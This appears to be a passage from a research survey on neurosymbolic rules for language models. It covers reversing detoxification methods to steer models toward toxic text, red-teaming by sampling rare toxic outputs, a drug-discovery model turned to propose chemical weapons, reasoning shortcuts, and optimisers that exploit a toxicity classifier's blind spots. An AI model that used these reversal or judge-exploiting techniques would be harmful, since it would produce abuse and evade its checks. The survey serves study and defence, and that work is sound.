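SConE was the more effective method for both reducing and increasing toxicity. Only one of the 400 prompts led to a toxic continuation when the aim was to reduce toxicity, compared with 375 when the aim was to increase it. The paper's table marks higher toxicity as the better result in the second case, which fits the argument that control succeeds when the output meets the target, whatever the target is.

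The results for the non-toxic prompts are the most worrying. Without steering, 20 of the 200 prompts led to toxic text. Best-of-n raised the number to 74, and SConE raised it to 176. Best-of-n can only choose among texts that the model writes on its own, so it has few toxic texts to choose from when toxic continuations are rare. SConE changes the probabilities during writing, so it can reach texts that the model would hardly ever produce. The same ability makes SConE better than best-of-n at protecting against toxic text.

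However, the figures of 0.25% and 93.75% are both the share of prompts with at least one toxic text among ten continuations, which is a strict test of detoxification but a lenient test of steering toward toxicity. If every continuation had an independent 24% chance of being toxic, about 94% of prompts would have at least one toxic continuation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that nearly all the steered texts were toxic. An equally strict test of steering toward toxicity would use the lowest toxicity score among the ten.

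The researchers did report such a measure when they steered film reviews towards positive sentiment. The lowest score among ten reviews averaged 84.5 out of 100 with SConE and 12.8 without it. SConE can therefore control nearly every output for at least one property, and it may be able to do the same for toxicity.

Fluency, as measured by perplexity, also fell more when SConE increased toxicity. Perplexity rose by 96%, compared with 22% when SConE reduced toxicity. Ahmed and colleagues link this to how rarely the base model writes toxic text after a non-toxic prompt. The rise may overstate the loss of quality, because the larger Llama model that computed the perplexity can also assign low probability to a fluent insult.

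A more serious limitation is that the same classifier both steered the text and scored it, so any text it wrongly scored in the intended direction would count as a success. The researchers treat the score as the ground truth because it is what they told the method to optimise. Eshraghi and colleagues are more cautious about the automatic scores in their own experiments, partly because the classifiers have a known bias against text that mentions identities. A program optimised for a high score could exploit this bias by producing harmless sentences that mention a minority. When steered away from harm, it could produce insults that the classifier fails to detect. A second classifier would have provided some check, and human judges would have provided a better one.

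The experiment's setup also limits what we can conclude from it. Twenty-five tokens make a sentence or two, which is enough for an insult but not for a propaganda article. The model was tiny even by 2025 standards, and the experiment didn't test whether SConE could overcome the safety training of a large commercial assistant.

Finally, the verifier was a neural network, not a logical rule. SConE borrows its circuits and local distribution from neurosymbolic research, but nobody could read its definition of toxicity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a method of semantic control can work in both directions, but only indirect evidence about control by written rules. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse the method to produce harmful content, and hope that future work will place guardrails on language models.

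### Producing toxic text for red-teaming

Other researchers have steered a model towards toxicity for a protective purpose: red-teaming, which means provoking a system's failures so that its developers can find and correct them. This is difficult when the failures are rare. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, worked with text models whose output was toxic 1% of the time or less, so a tester sampling at random would have to read hundreds of texts to find a few toxic ones.

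A diffusion model for text starts with noise or blanks and refines a whole passage over many steps, instead of writing one token after another. The steering method, called Feynman-Kac steering, refines several drafts at once. At intervals it scores the passage that each draft seems likely to become. It copies promising drafts, drops poor ones and continues. The aim is to sample from

p(x) × exp(λ × r(x)),

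rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here p(x) is the model's own probability for the text x, r(x) is a reward and λ sets how much the reward matters. If the reward changes sign, the method avoids what it previously sought.

Singhal and colleagues used a toxicity classifier as the reward and raised the share of one model's texts that were toxic from 0.3% to 64.7%. Their method did better than both best-of-n and guidance by the classifier's gradient. It also needs less from the verifier than SConE does, because it uses only the score and no gradient. Any program that returns a number could therefore act as the verifier, including one that checks a logical rule.

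The reward came from the same toxicity classifier that SConE used, so some of its errors affect both experiments. The steered model was also weak. It had 170 million parameters, and in a separate test of text quality its unsteered output had a perplexity of 85, compared with 14 for a version of GPT-2. Its high rate of toxic text doesn't mean that someone misusing it would get convincing prose.

Singhal and colleagues propose using the toxic samples to test systems before release and to train other models to recognise and reject toxic input, which complicates the case against the technique. A developer who wants a better filter may need examples of what it should catch. The calculation is the same whether or not a run causes harm, which depends on who runs it and what they do with the text.

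### A penalty turned into a reward

A well-known example of reversal comes from drug discovery. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a generative model that proposes new molecules. The model normally worked with a score that rewarded the wanted biological effect and penalised predicted toxicity to humans:

score = predicted benefit − predicted toxicity.

As a thought experiment about misuse, the researchers changed the program's penalty for predicted toxicity into a reward. Within hours, it had generated tens of thousands of candidates that it predicted to be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of these candidates.

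In this case, the dangerous information was in the toxicity predictor, which was meant to keep patients safe. The generator could propose many kinds of molecules, and the predictor identified the harmful ones. The toxicity classifiers in the language experiments do the same for text. Making such a detector more accurate improves it as a safeguard but also makes it more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

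The experiment also produced only predictions. Someone would still have to make a substance and confirm its effects, and both steps require skills and materials that the program doesn't supply. Abusive text can be sent as soon as the model has written it.

### What the negation of a word list produces

Logical rules are a harder test of the symmetry argument, because a formula contains only what somebody wrote in it. The rule in the 2023 detoxification experiment was, in effect, "no listed word appears at any position". Its negation is "at least one listed word appears at some position". The rule restricts the whole text, but a friendly birthday message with one listed swearword would satisfy the negation.

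The negated rule is a weak constraint. Suppose that each position in a 20-token text has an independent 1% chance of holding a listed word. The chance that the text contains no listed word is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the chance that it contains at least one is about 18%. Of the texts with at least one, 91% have exactly one. A model conditioned on the negated rule would therefore write mostly ordinary sentences with a single listed word in each. Some would be insults, but others would be film dialogue or complaints about the weather.

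The rule also contains no information about words outside its list. To build it, Ahmed and colleagues converted their word list into 871 tokens and put every other token in the vocabulary into one catch-all class. The circuit therefore treats a threat, a political argument and a recipe identically if none of them contains a listed word. This is a known weakness when the rule serves as a safeguard, but it also limits misuse. The negated rule can force profanity into a text, but it can't make the text persuasive or make it attack a particular person for a particular reason.

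A misuser could write a more specific rule instead of a plain negation. For example, a formula could require a person's name and an insult in the same sentence, and a hard constraint would guarantee that both appear. But the model would still have to connect them, and "Nobody should call Anna an idiot" satisfies the formula. Adding detail to the rule makes the output more predictable but leaves less for the model to write. To guarantee a particular false accusation, the misuser would have to spell it out in the rule, and so would already have written the harmful part.

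Training with a rule may have wider effects than enforcing it word by word. In the 2023 experiment, Ahmed and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on the less toxic half of its own writing, as rated by the Perspective classifier. They applied the word rule to toxic texts because they expected small variations on a toxic sentence to be toxic as well. The classifier thus supplied some of the meaning that the word list lacked. Fully reversing the procedure would also require reversing the choice of training texts, and any general increase in abuse might come from those texts rather than from the logical rule. The paper doesn't test this.

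Negating a rule is more dangerous when the rule governs actions than when it governs text. A negated rule about text usually requires only one rude word. But the negation of "the agent never deletes a file outside its working folder" requires the agent to delete at least one such file, and that one deletion may do all the harm an attacker wants. The same is true of a rule against unauthorised payments.

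An attacker can sometimes use a rule exactly as its developers wrote it, without reversing it, as the earlier case of valid but malicious database queries shows.

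## Do the symbols mean what the rules assume?

A rule such as "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" applies to the symbols "pedestrian" and "red light". A car's camera supplies only pixels, so a network must turn each picture into symbols, and the rule works on whatever symbols the network outputs. Researchers call connecting symbols to the things they stand for symbol grounding. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction that Harnad drew in 1990. A system discriminates between horses and cats if it gives them different symbols, but it identifies them only if the symbol it gives to horses is the one that people use for horses. Mättas and colleagues note that developers of language models also use "grounding" for retrieving and citing documents, which doesn't by itself give symbols the right meaning.

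Renaming the symbol "pedestrian" to "C3" would not change the trained network, because the calculation doesn't use the name. Training data usually contain pictures and the correct final answers, called labels, but not the correct symbols, because somebody would have to annotate them by hand. The network therefore learns its symbols indirectly, from whether the rule turns them into the right label. A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model satisfies its rules and predicts correctly but gives its symbols the wrong meaning.

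### A shortcut that gets every label right

Suppose a network sees pictures of two handwritten binary digits. The rule is exclusive-or, so the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Digits in the picture | Correct label | Digits the network reports | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
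| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every XOR label right, because flipping both digits doesn't change whether they differ ((1 − a) ⊕ (1 − b) = a ⊕ b). This is true of every possible pair, so more training data of the same kind can't expose the error.

The car's rule has a similar weakness. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops for them, because the rule requires it to stop for either. But suppose a company reuses the network in an autonomous ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. The new rule is correct, but when somebody steps into the road during an emergency, the network detects a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on without breaking the rule.

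Shortcuts are harmless in some uses. Marconato and colleagues point out in their 2026 overview that shortcuts don't make the labels less accurate or less compliant with the rule, so a car that keeps its original rule and drives in familiar conditions may never make a wrong decision because of one. Rules about tokens, such as a JSON schema or a list of banned words, avoid the problem because a program can read the tokens directly.

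### When shortcuts arise, and how to count them

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) identifies four causes: the rule, the training data, the training objective and the range of readings the network can learn.

A rule allows shortcuts when several combinations of symbols give the same label. If the label is 2a + b, where a and b are binary symbols, the four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a correct label reveals both symbols. If the label is "a or b", three combinations give the same label, and the network can confuse them without penalty. Marra and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a network reads three pictures of digits and the rule requires only that the first two add up to the third. The network can satisfy this rule by reading every picture as 0.

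Gaps in the training data can also let a network misread symbols and still get the right answers. Suppose a network learns addition from only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would rule this out. The first determines the value of 5, and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

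If the correct symbols determine a single label, the number of shortcuts in which the network always gives the same reading for the same true symbols is

(number of maps α such that β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1.

Here g is a true combination of symbols, α(g) is the network's output for it, and β applies the rule. The 1 stands for the correct reading. In the exclusive-or example, the pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 share a label, so the network can output either pair for each of them, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. The other two pairs also give 4, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible readings in total. One is correct, leaving 15 shortcuts.

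The number of shortcuts grows quickly, because M combinations with the same label contribute a factor of M to the power M. Suppose a car may go only when it sees a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. The other seven combinations all mean "stop", so there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

These counts assume that the network can learn any mapping. If it has to read each digit separately with the same parameters, it has only four ways to read a binary digit: correctly, flipped, always as 0 or always as 1. The last two give the wrong label for unequal digits, so the flip is the only shortcut left. If the rule is addition instead of exclusive-or, the flip fails too, because the network would read two 0s as two 1s and get a sum of 2 instead of 0.

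In 2023, Wang and others proved a guarantee based on this last observation. It applies when the network reads each input separately and the rules give a different label for a pair of 0s, a pair of 1s, a pair of 2s and so on. For pairs of inputs, the symbol error rate is then at most proportional to the square root of the label error rate. Cutting label errors to a hundredth would cut the limit on symbol errors to a tenth.

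Developers can look for shortcuts before training. The tool countrss turns the counting problem into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has, assuming the network processes each object separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead examines whether the constraints allow exactly one mapping. It attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, such as two symbols that can be swapped without violating any constraint. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) analyzes when such symmetries account for the alternative solutions of real rules. Checking for swaps alone isn't enough, because a rule may exclude every swap and still allow another shortcut.

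### Label accuracy and symbol accuracy in experiments

The 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues tested three methods: the semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and DeepProbLog, which applies a probabilistic logic program to the network's symbols. For each method, the researchers collected 30 networks that predicted the labels almost perfectly on data that included every combination of symbols. On exclusive-or with three digits, all the networks had learned a shortcut. On the addition of two handwritten digits, 97% of the DeepProbLog networks had learned one, as had 83% of the semantic loss networks and all of the Logic Tensor Networks.

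When the researchers changed the networks to process each digit separately, none learned a shortcut on either task. This doesn't contradict the two-digit example, because flipping three digits changes the exclusive-or label.

Reading the digits separately wasn't enough when the training data had gaps. In another addition task, the researchers used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get the sums right. On a 100-point scale, the F1 scores for the sums were 85 for DeepProbLog, 99 for the semantic loss and 98 for Logic Tensor Networks, but the scores for the individual digits were all below 1.

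The third test used real driving scenes from the BDD-OIA dataset, which has 21 yes-or-no symbols for each scene and four possible actions, such as stopping and turning left. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for actions but 39.4 for symbols. A concept bottleneck model without the logical rules scored 70.8 for actions and 62.1 for symbols. The rules kept DeepProbLog's actions consistent with its symbols but didn't make those symbols more accurate than the other model's.

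These experiments show that shortcuts arise easily in standard tests, but nobody has a good estimate of how common they are in deployed systems. The networks also date from 2023, and a modern vision model trained on millions of captioned pictures may already have a sound concept of a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues consider this plausible in their 2026 overview, but cite 2025 findings that such models can still misidentify basic visual concepts.

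### The assumption that symbols are independent

A network with a shortcut usually assigns high confidence to its wrong symbols. One reason is that many systems treat the symbols in a given picture as independent of each other, as in the earlier calculation for "cat", "dog" and "animal". This limits the kinds of uncertainty the network can represent.

Suppose a picture shows a pedestrian, but the training data doesn't determine whether to label it "pedestrian" or "red light". The correct output would give each reading a probability of 0.5 and rule out "neither". A network that treats the symbols as independent can't represent this. If it gives each symbol 0.5, the probability of neither is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the car would have a 25% probability of going. Training penalises that error until the network gives at least one symbol a probability of 1. Under the exclusive-or rule, it has to give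 each symbol a probability of either 0 or 1. In 2025, van Krieken and others proved that, for most ways of applying the rules, independence prevents awareness of shortcuts.

Marra and colleagues reply that neurosymbolic AI doesn't require independence, and that the designer chooses whether to assume it. Other models assign probabilities to whole combinations of symbols, but usually need more computation. Assuming independence is also different from having a network process each object in a picture separately, which limits the shortcuts it can learn. Independence limits how the network can represent uncertainty between those shortcuts.

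### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to supply the correct symbols during training. In the driving test, this raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. Many symbols were still wrong, partly because the human annotations for left turns were poor. Ruling out every shortcut could require annotated examples of every combination of symbols, and 21 yes-or-no symbols have about 2.1 million combinations.

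Developers can reduce the annotation needed by labelling a few typical examples of each symbol and training the network to classify new pictures by their similarity to those examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that this can remove as many shortcuts as full annotation if the pictures for each symbol form a separate cluster inside the network. Street scenes may not meet that condition, and the method didn't eliminate the shortcuts in BDD-OIA.

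Reconstruction needs no annotation. A second network redraws the original picture from the first network's symbols and separate information about style, and training penalises differences from the original. If the first network reads both 3 and 5 as 4, the second can't determine which to draw. But a network that consistently swaps 3 and 5 keeps all the information, so reconstruction can't detect the swap. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of reconstruction and of symbol labels. Redrawing a busy street is also much harder than redrawing a digit.

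The table gives symbol scores from the even-and-odd addition task. "Spreading" is a penalty that encourages the network to use all the symbols about equally often across the data.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Symbol labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Spreading | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Symbol labels and spreading | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
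| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy was enough by itself, and some made the final answers worse. Reconstruction lowered the label score of Logic Tensor Networks from 98 to 76. Combining remedies worked well for two of the methods but not for the semantic loss, perhaps because that method predicts the labels with a separate layer.

Training on several tasks at once gave the best results. In a test with three pairs of digits, networks that learned only to add had symbol scores of about zero, and those that learned only to multiply scored between 38 and 78. Networks that learned both scored between 98 and 99.8. This approach requires a second set of labels and a second task that separates the right symbols from the wrong ones. Such a task may be hard to find. Asking which digit is larger, for example, can leave a shortcut in place.

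Even addition and multiplication together don't always force a network to read the numbers correctly. Given the pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2, a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets both sums and both products right, although Marconato and colleagues claim in their 2026 overview that only the correct reading is possible. Adding the pair 5, 3 would expose the swap, because the network would read it as 4 and 2 and report a sum of 6 instead of 8.

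Another approach leaves the shortcut in place but lowers the model's confidence in the symbols it affects. A method called bears trains several networks to interpret the symbols differently. One may classify pedestrians as red lights while another does the reverse. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for both symbols but high confidence for green lights, which all the networks classify alike. In its developers' tests, bears identified doubtful symbols better than other ways of estimating uncertainty, but it requires training five to ten networks. A later method, NeSyDM, trains a single diffusion model in which each symbol can depend on the ones before it. Its confidence levels were at least as accurate as those from bears. Developers can then focus their annotation on the doubtful symbols.

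Researchers are still looking for less demanding methods. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tie each network output to exactly one logical statement and report far fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods. They tested this on variants of the handwritten-digit data, where symbols are much easier to separate than in traffic.

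### False explanations from valid derivations

When the car mistakes a pedestrian for a red light and stops, its log contains a valid derivation: there is a red light, the rule requires a car to stop at red lights, so the car stops. But the explanation is false because there was no red light. An auditor who checked only the symbols and the rule would find no violation.

The same error can undermine a mathematical proof about the system. Suppose an engineer proves that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is present. If the network never reports that symbol for real pedestrians, the proof is still valid but doesn't show that the car stops for them. Marra and colleagues accept that a guarantee covers what the user intended only if the specification captures that intention and the model respects the meaning of the symbols.

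They also give the best defense of explicit symbols, that people can find and correct the wrong ones, as with the misread payslip in the loan example. An engineer can show the car 100 pictures of pedestrians and count how often it reports "pedestrian".

The reply holds only for systems that someone has tested on annotated pictures. One advantage developers claim for learning through rules is that it avoids this annotation. But testing needs far fewer annotations than training, so a developer who can't afford to label a whole training set may still be able to check the finished network.

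Tests that don't need annotated symbols find only some shortcuts. A developer can train several networks and compare their symbols. If networks that predict every label correctly produce different symbols for the same input, at least one network has the wrong symbols, but matching symbols may all be wrong in the same way. Another test counts the different combinations of symbols a network outputs, which reveals merged symbols but not swapped ones. An engineer who finds a consistent swap can easily fix it by exchanging the two names, but renaming can't separate pedestrians from red lights if the network has merged them into one symbol.

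To check whether a particular car's symbols mean what its rules assume, a tester would first check whether the rules and training data allow the symbols more than one meaning. If they do, the tester would collect pictures that distinguish between those meanings, such as pictures of pedestrians with no red light and of red lights with no pedestrian, and compare the network's symbols with human annotations. If the network correctly reported a pedestrian and no red light in all 300 randomly chosen pictures of the first kind, the tester could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar pictures was below about 1%. The pictures with only a red light need the same test, because a network that reported a pedestrian and no red light in every picture would pass the first one. The company would have to repeat the work whenever it changed the cameras, moved to unfamiliar streets or used the symbols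 in a new rule.

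## Does a rule that is always obeyed prevent the harm it targets?

A developer who bans a list of slurs and profanities avoids the problem of wrong symbols, and a suitable decoding method can guarantee that no listed word appears. But the developer wants to prevent toxic text, and people can insult or threaten each other without those words. Detoxification is therefore a good test of whether obeying a rule prevents the harm it targets, because a program can enforce the list exactly while a separate judge rates how toxic the text is.

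The answer depends on how much of the harm breaks the rule:

p(harm | rule obeyed) = p(harm and rule obeyed) / p(rule obeyed).

Perfect enforcement of a rule prevents all the harm it targets only if every harmful output breaks the rule. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, 100 of them toxic, and the rule blocks any reply that contains a word on a list. The list blocks 30 of the toxic replies, along with 20 harmless ones, such as a quotation from a film. Of the 950 replies that remain, 70 are toxic, so perfect enforcement lowers the toxic share from 10% to 7.4%. A mask on the next token may do worse, because if it blocks a swearword halfway through an insult, the model may finish the insult with a milder word.

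### Training GPT-2 to avoid a word list

In their 2023 experiment, Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) on its own non-toxic text, then tried adding the pseudo-semantic loss, which penalised the model for putting probability on listed words. They also tested each version with word banning. The table shows toxicity probability, with 25 continuations for each prompt.

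| Version of GPT-2 | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 34.11% | 67.27% | 24.85% | 25.85 |
| Fine-tuned | 14.05% | 35.72% | 7.99% | 28.72 |
| Fine-tuned with the loss | 9.80% | 20.07% | 6.93% | 28.14 |
| Unchanged, with word banning | 27.92% | 57.86% | 19.56% | 22.24 |
| Fine-tuned, with word banning | 10.73% | 27.05% | 6.17% | 24.91 |
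| Fine-tuned with the loss, with word banning | 9.20% | 18.71% | 6.55% | 24.19 |

The perplexities for word banning come from less toxic text, so they are comparable only with each other.

Banning words alone did not prevent most of the toxic output. GPT-2 could no longer write a listed word, but 57.86% of toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation. Fine-tuning with the loss reduced the figure to 20.07%, even though that model could still write listed words. Adding the ban to the fine-tuned model made little further difference.

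Training probably helped more than the word ban because it changes how the model both starts and finishes a sentence. The ban takes effect only when the model is about to write a listed word, and by then the sentence may already be hostile.

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which used no logical rule. The loss accounted for 4.3 points of the 24.3-percentage-point drop in toxicity probability across all prompts, and 15.7 points of the 47.2-point drop on toxic prompts. On non-toxic prompts, toxicity probability was lowest with fine-tuning and word banning but without the loss.

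The loss didn't make the model less fluent as measured by perplexity, which was slightly lower than with fine-tuning alone. However, the Perspective classifier both selected the text for fine-tuning and scored the results. If it consistently missed some kind of insult, the fine-tuned model could have learned to write such insults and still received good scores.

### Enforcing the list on Llama 3

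Ahmed and colleagues later used Gen-C to test a hard constraint on a newer model, Llama 3 8B, again with a list of banned words.

| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.26% | 38.30% | 7.60% | 14.45 |
| Word banning | 12.47% | 32.43% | 6.93% | 14.50 |
| Gen-C | 11.04% | 28.00% | 6.35% | 14.50 |

Gen-C prevents every listed word from appearing, but more than a quarter of toxic prompts still yield a toxic continuation. Across all prompts, it reduced the probability of toxicity by about 23%. The average toxicity score of each prompt's worst continuation fell less, from 0.25 to 0.23.

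Two systems can obey a rule equally well and still differ in how much harm they prevent. On toxic prompts, Gen-C reduced toxicity probability by 10.3 points, compared with 5.9 for word banning. Both used the same list, so the difference must come from what they replaced the forbidden text with. Word banning decides one token at a time and may be unable to recover from a hostile opening, while Gen-C considers the whole text and can change earlier words too.

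It is unclear how often individual continuations were toxic, because the paper reports 5 continuations per prompt in the caption of the results table but 25 in the main text. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a toxicity probability of 28% would mean that 6.4% of continuations were toxic with 5 per prompt, but only 1.3% with 25. The comparison between the three methods still holds if they all had the same number of continuations per prompt.

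A longer list of banned words would catch more toxic text, but some harm depends on the conversation rather than the words. Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) point out in *CLICK* that language models sometimes agree with toxic input. If a user makes a racist remark and the model replies "Yes, exactly", the reply is harmful, but a developer could not reasonably ban the word "yes". A longer list would also block more harmless text, such as a support assistant repeating a slur to a user who wants help reporting it.

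### Replacing the list with a verifier

A developer can instead train a classifier to recognise toxic text and require every output to score below a threshold. In *CLICK*, the classifier scores a reply together with the conversation before it, so it can in principle detect harmful agreement.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025) build such a threshold into a diffusion model, which refines a whole passage over many steps. After each step, their program checks the passage against the constraint. If the passage fails, the program looks for the smallest change to the model's token probabilities that would make it pass. It gradually increases a penalty for exceeding the threshold until the passage meets the constraint or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

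No formula defines toxicity in general, so the researchers trained a neural network to score it, using comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. This network had 1.3 billion parameters, while the diffusion model that wrote the text had only 110 million. The researchers tested the diffusion model with prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and counted how many outputs scored above each toxicity threshold.

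| Model | Mean perplexity | Above 0.25 | Above 0.50 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1 | 36.3% | 23.8% | 16.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.7 | 34.9% | 27.8% | 23.1% |
| Diffusion model, no constraint | 46.7 | 32.1% | 23.2% | 17.2% |
| Diffusion model, limit of 0.75 | 54.9 | not given | not given | 0.0% |
| Diffusion model, limit of 0.50 | 59.4 | not given | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Diffusion model, limit of 0.25 | 61.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

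The constrained model never exceeded its limit in the test, but its text was less fluent. Under the strictest limit, mean perplexity rose by 32% and median perplexity by only 14%, which suggests that the constraint made some texts much worse and left most nearly as fluent as before.

Christopher and colleagues say their method's outputs certifiably satisfy the constraints, but their formal guarantee applies only when the set of permitted outputs is convex, meaning that any blend of two permitted outputs is also permitted. A neural toxicity classifier doesn't generally define such a set. The zeros in the table are therefore experimental results, and different prompts might produce a violation.

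Even a complete guarantee would apply to the classifier's score, not to toxicity itself. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of toxic replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If a model writes 1,000 replies, of which 100 are toxic, enforcing the threshold leaves 10 toxic replies and 855 harmless ones. The toxic share falls from 10% to 1.2%, a much better result than the word list gave in the earlier example. But the classifier's errors become the system's errors, and the developer can no longer find them by reading the rule.

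Two other experiments in the paper show that whether obeying a rule prevents harm depends on what the rule describes. In one, the program planned routes for robots that shared a floor. The rule required every pair of robots to stay at least the sum of their radii apart, which for round robots is the same as not colliding. Obeying the rule therefore prevents collisions, at least in the simulation, but the program couldn't always find routes that obeyed it. On maps of practical settings, it succeeded every time with three robots and 93% of the time with nine. The better of two rival methods succeeded 45% of the time with nine.

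In the other experiment, the program generated molecules and repaired any that contained one of five chemical structures associated with toxicity. None of the finished molecules contained those structures. The method produced about 474 molecules that were both new and "non-toxic", compared with 132 for the best competing method. But "non-toxic" means only that a molecule contained none of the five structures. Those five come from a standard filter that covers many more, and a molecule could pass the whole filter and still be poisonous.

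The rule for robots is hard to satisfy but describes the harm precisely. The rule for molecules is easy to satisfy but, like rules against toxic text, describes the harm only roughly.

### When a system optimises against its judge

A classifier's error rate on ordinary text may not apply when a system searches for text the classifier will accept, because the search may find toxic text that the classifier misses.

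Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, describe a method that searches in this way. It makes small changes to the numbers that represent the user's prompt inside the model, generates a continuation for each change and scores it with a toxicity classifier. It then moves these numbers in the direction that seems to lower the score. The prompt's wording stays the same, and the search stops as soon as the score falls below 0.5.

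They tested the method on 1,199 difficult prompts. With three continuations per prompt and little randomness in word choice, the larger GPT-2 model they used produced at least one toxic continuation for 63.9% of prompts. The method reduced this to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 4.13 to 5.53. In a harder test with 25 continuations per prompt and more randomness, the share fell from 99.1% to zero and perplexity rose from 7.66 to 13.98.

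The result of zero means that no continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The highest score for each prompt still averaged 0.324. If Perspective's estimates were accurate for these texts, about a third of those highest-scoring continuations would be toxic. The estimates might be less accurate than usual, because the method had selected the texts for their scores.

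Saglam and Kalogerias partly addressed this by rescoring the texts from the first test with Detoxify, an open classifier that the method had not used. The scores stayed low, which is good evidence that the method did more than exploit faults in Perspective. However, its advantage over a rival method shrank on GPT-2, where its average highest score was 25% lower with Perspective but only 6% lower with Detoxify. On another model, Qwen3-4B, it kept a large lead.

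A second classifier is a limited check because it may share some of the first one's errors. Detoxify learned from public comment datasets that Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective, helped create. If the people who labelled the comments overlooked a kind of insult, both classifiers could miss it.

Human raters are a better check, though they also disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues trained a chatbot to give unsafe replies a lower probability than safe ones. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe answers. For 8.4% of the prompts, an automatic classifier flagged at least one of the chatbot's 25 replies as unsafe, compared with 45.0% for a chatbot trained only on safe replies. Human raters then compared replies to 100 prompts and judged the new method's replies less toxic than those from other methods, but agreement among the raters was only fair to moderate.

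The same team trained on the classifier's yes-or-no labels instead of its exact scores, arguing that a model trained to lower a continuous score may inherit more of the classifier's biases. Using labels reduces the pressure to exploit small differences in the score, but it can't correct a label that is wrong.

### Errors that fall on minority groups

Toxicity classifiers are known to be biased against African American English and mentions of minority identities. This bias makes measurements of toxicity wrong, but when the classifier is used as a constraint, the bias prevents the model from writing harmless text, and stricter enforcement makes the problem worse. If a classifier wrongly flags 4% of harmless replies in one dialect and 12% in another, a system that always obeys it will block harmless replies three times as often in the second dialect.

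Word lists can cause the same kind of harm. Some groups have reclaimed slurs, and a list can't distinguish a group member using one with friends from a stranger using it as an insult.

Two studies from 2021 looked for these effects in detoxified models. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Albert Xu and others found that detoxification made models less useful for African American English and for text that mentions minority identities. They traced the problem to the toxicity data, where harmless features of a group's language often appear in text labelled toxic. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Johannes Welbl and others reported a similar loss for text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. They also found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed when the classifier still scored a text as highly toxic, so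 many of those scores were false alarms.

These studies tested older models and didn't test logical constraints, so the size of the effect may differ for Gen-C or a current assistant. The effect would also be easy to miss in overall perplexity. If 2% of the test text is in African American English and a method doubles the model's perplexity on that text, overall perplexity would rise by only 1.4%. The detoxification results for the pseudo-semantic loss, Gen-C and the diffusion model include overall perplexity but no separate figures for dialects.

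Not detoxifying a model also harms minorities, since they are often the targets of abusive text. Developers therefore need to measure, for each group, how much abuse a method prevents and how much harmless speech it suppresses.

### Measuring toxicity without Perspective

Perspective is still running but is due to close in December. Jigsaw planned to stop handling requests for access and larger quotas in February, and it offers no direct help with moving to another service. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for the measurement tools that researchers share.

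Perspective's closure will make older results harder to check. It has already changed over time, which is why Saglam and Kalogerias rescored every rival method instead of copying published figures. From January, researchers won't be able to do this with Perspective. They could rescore an older experiment's saved outputs with a different classifier, but they couldn't tell whether a different result came from the classifier or from an error in the original work.

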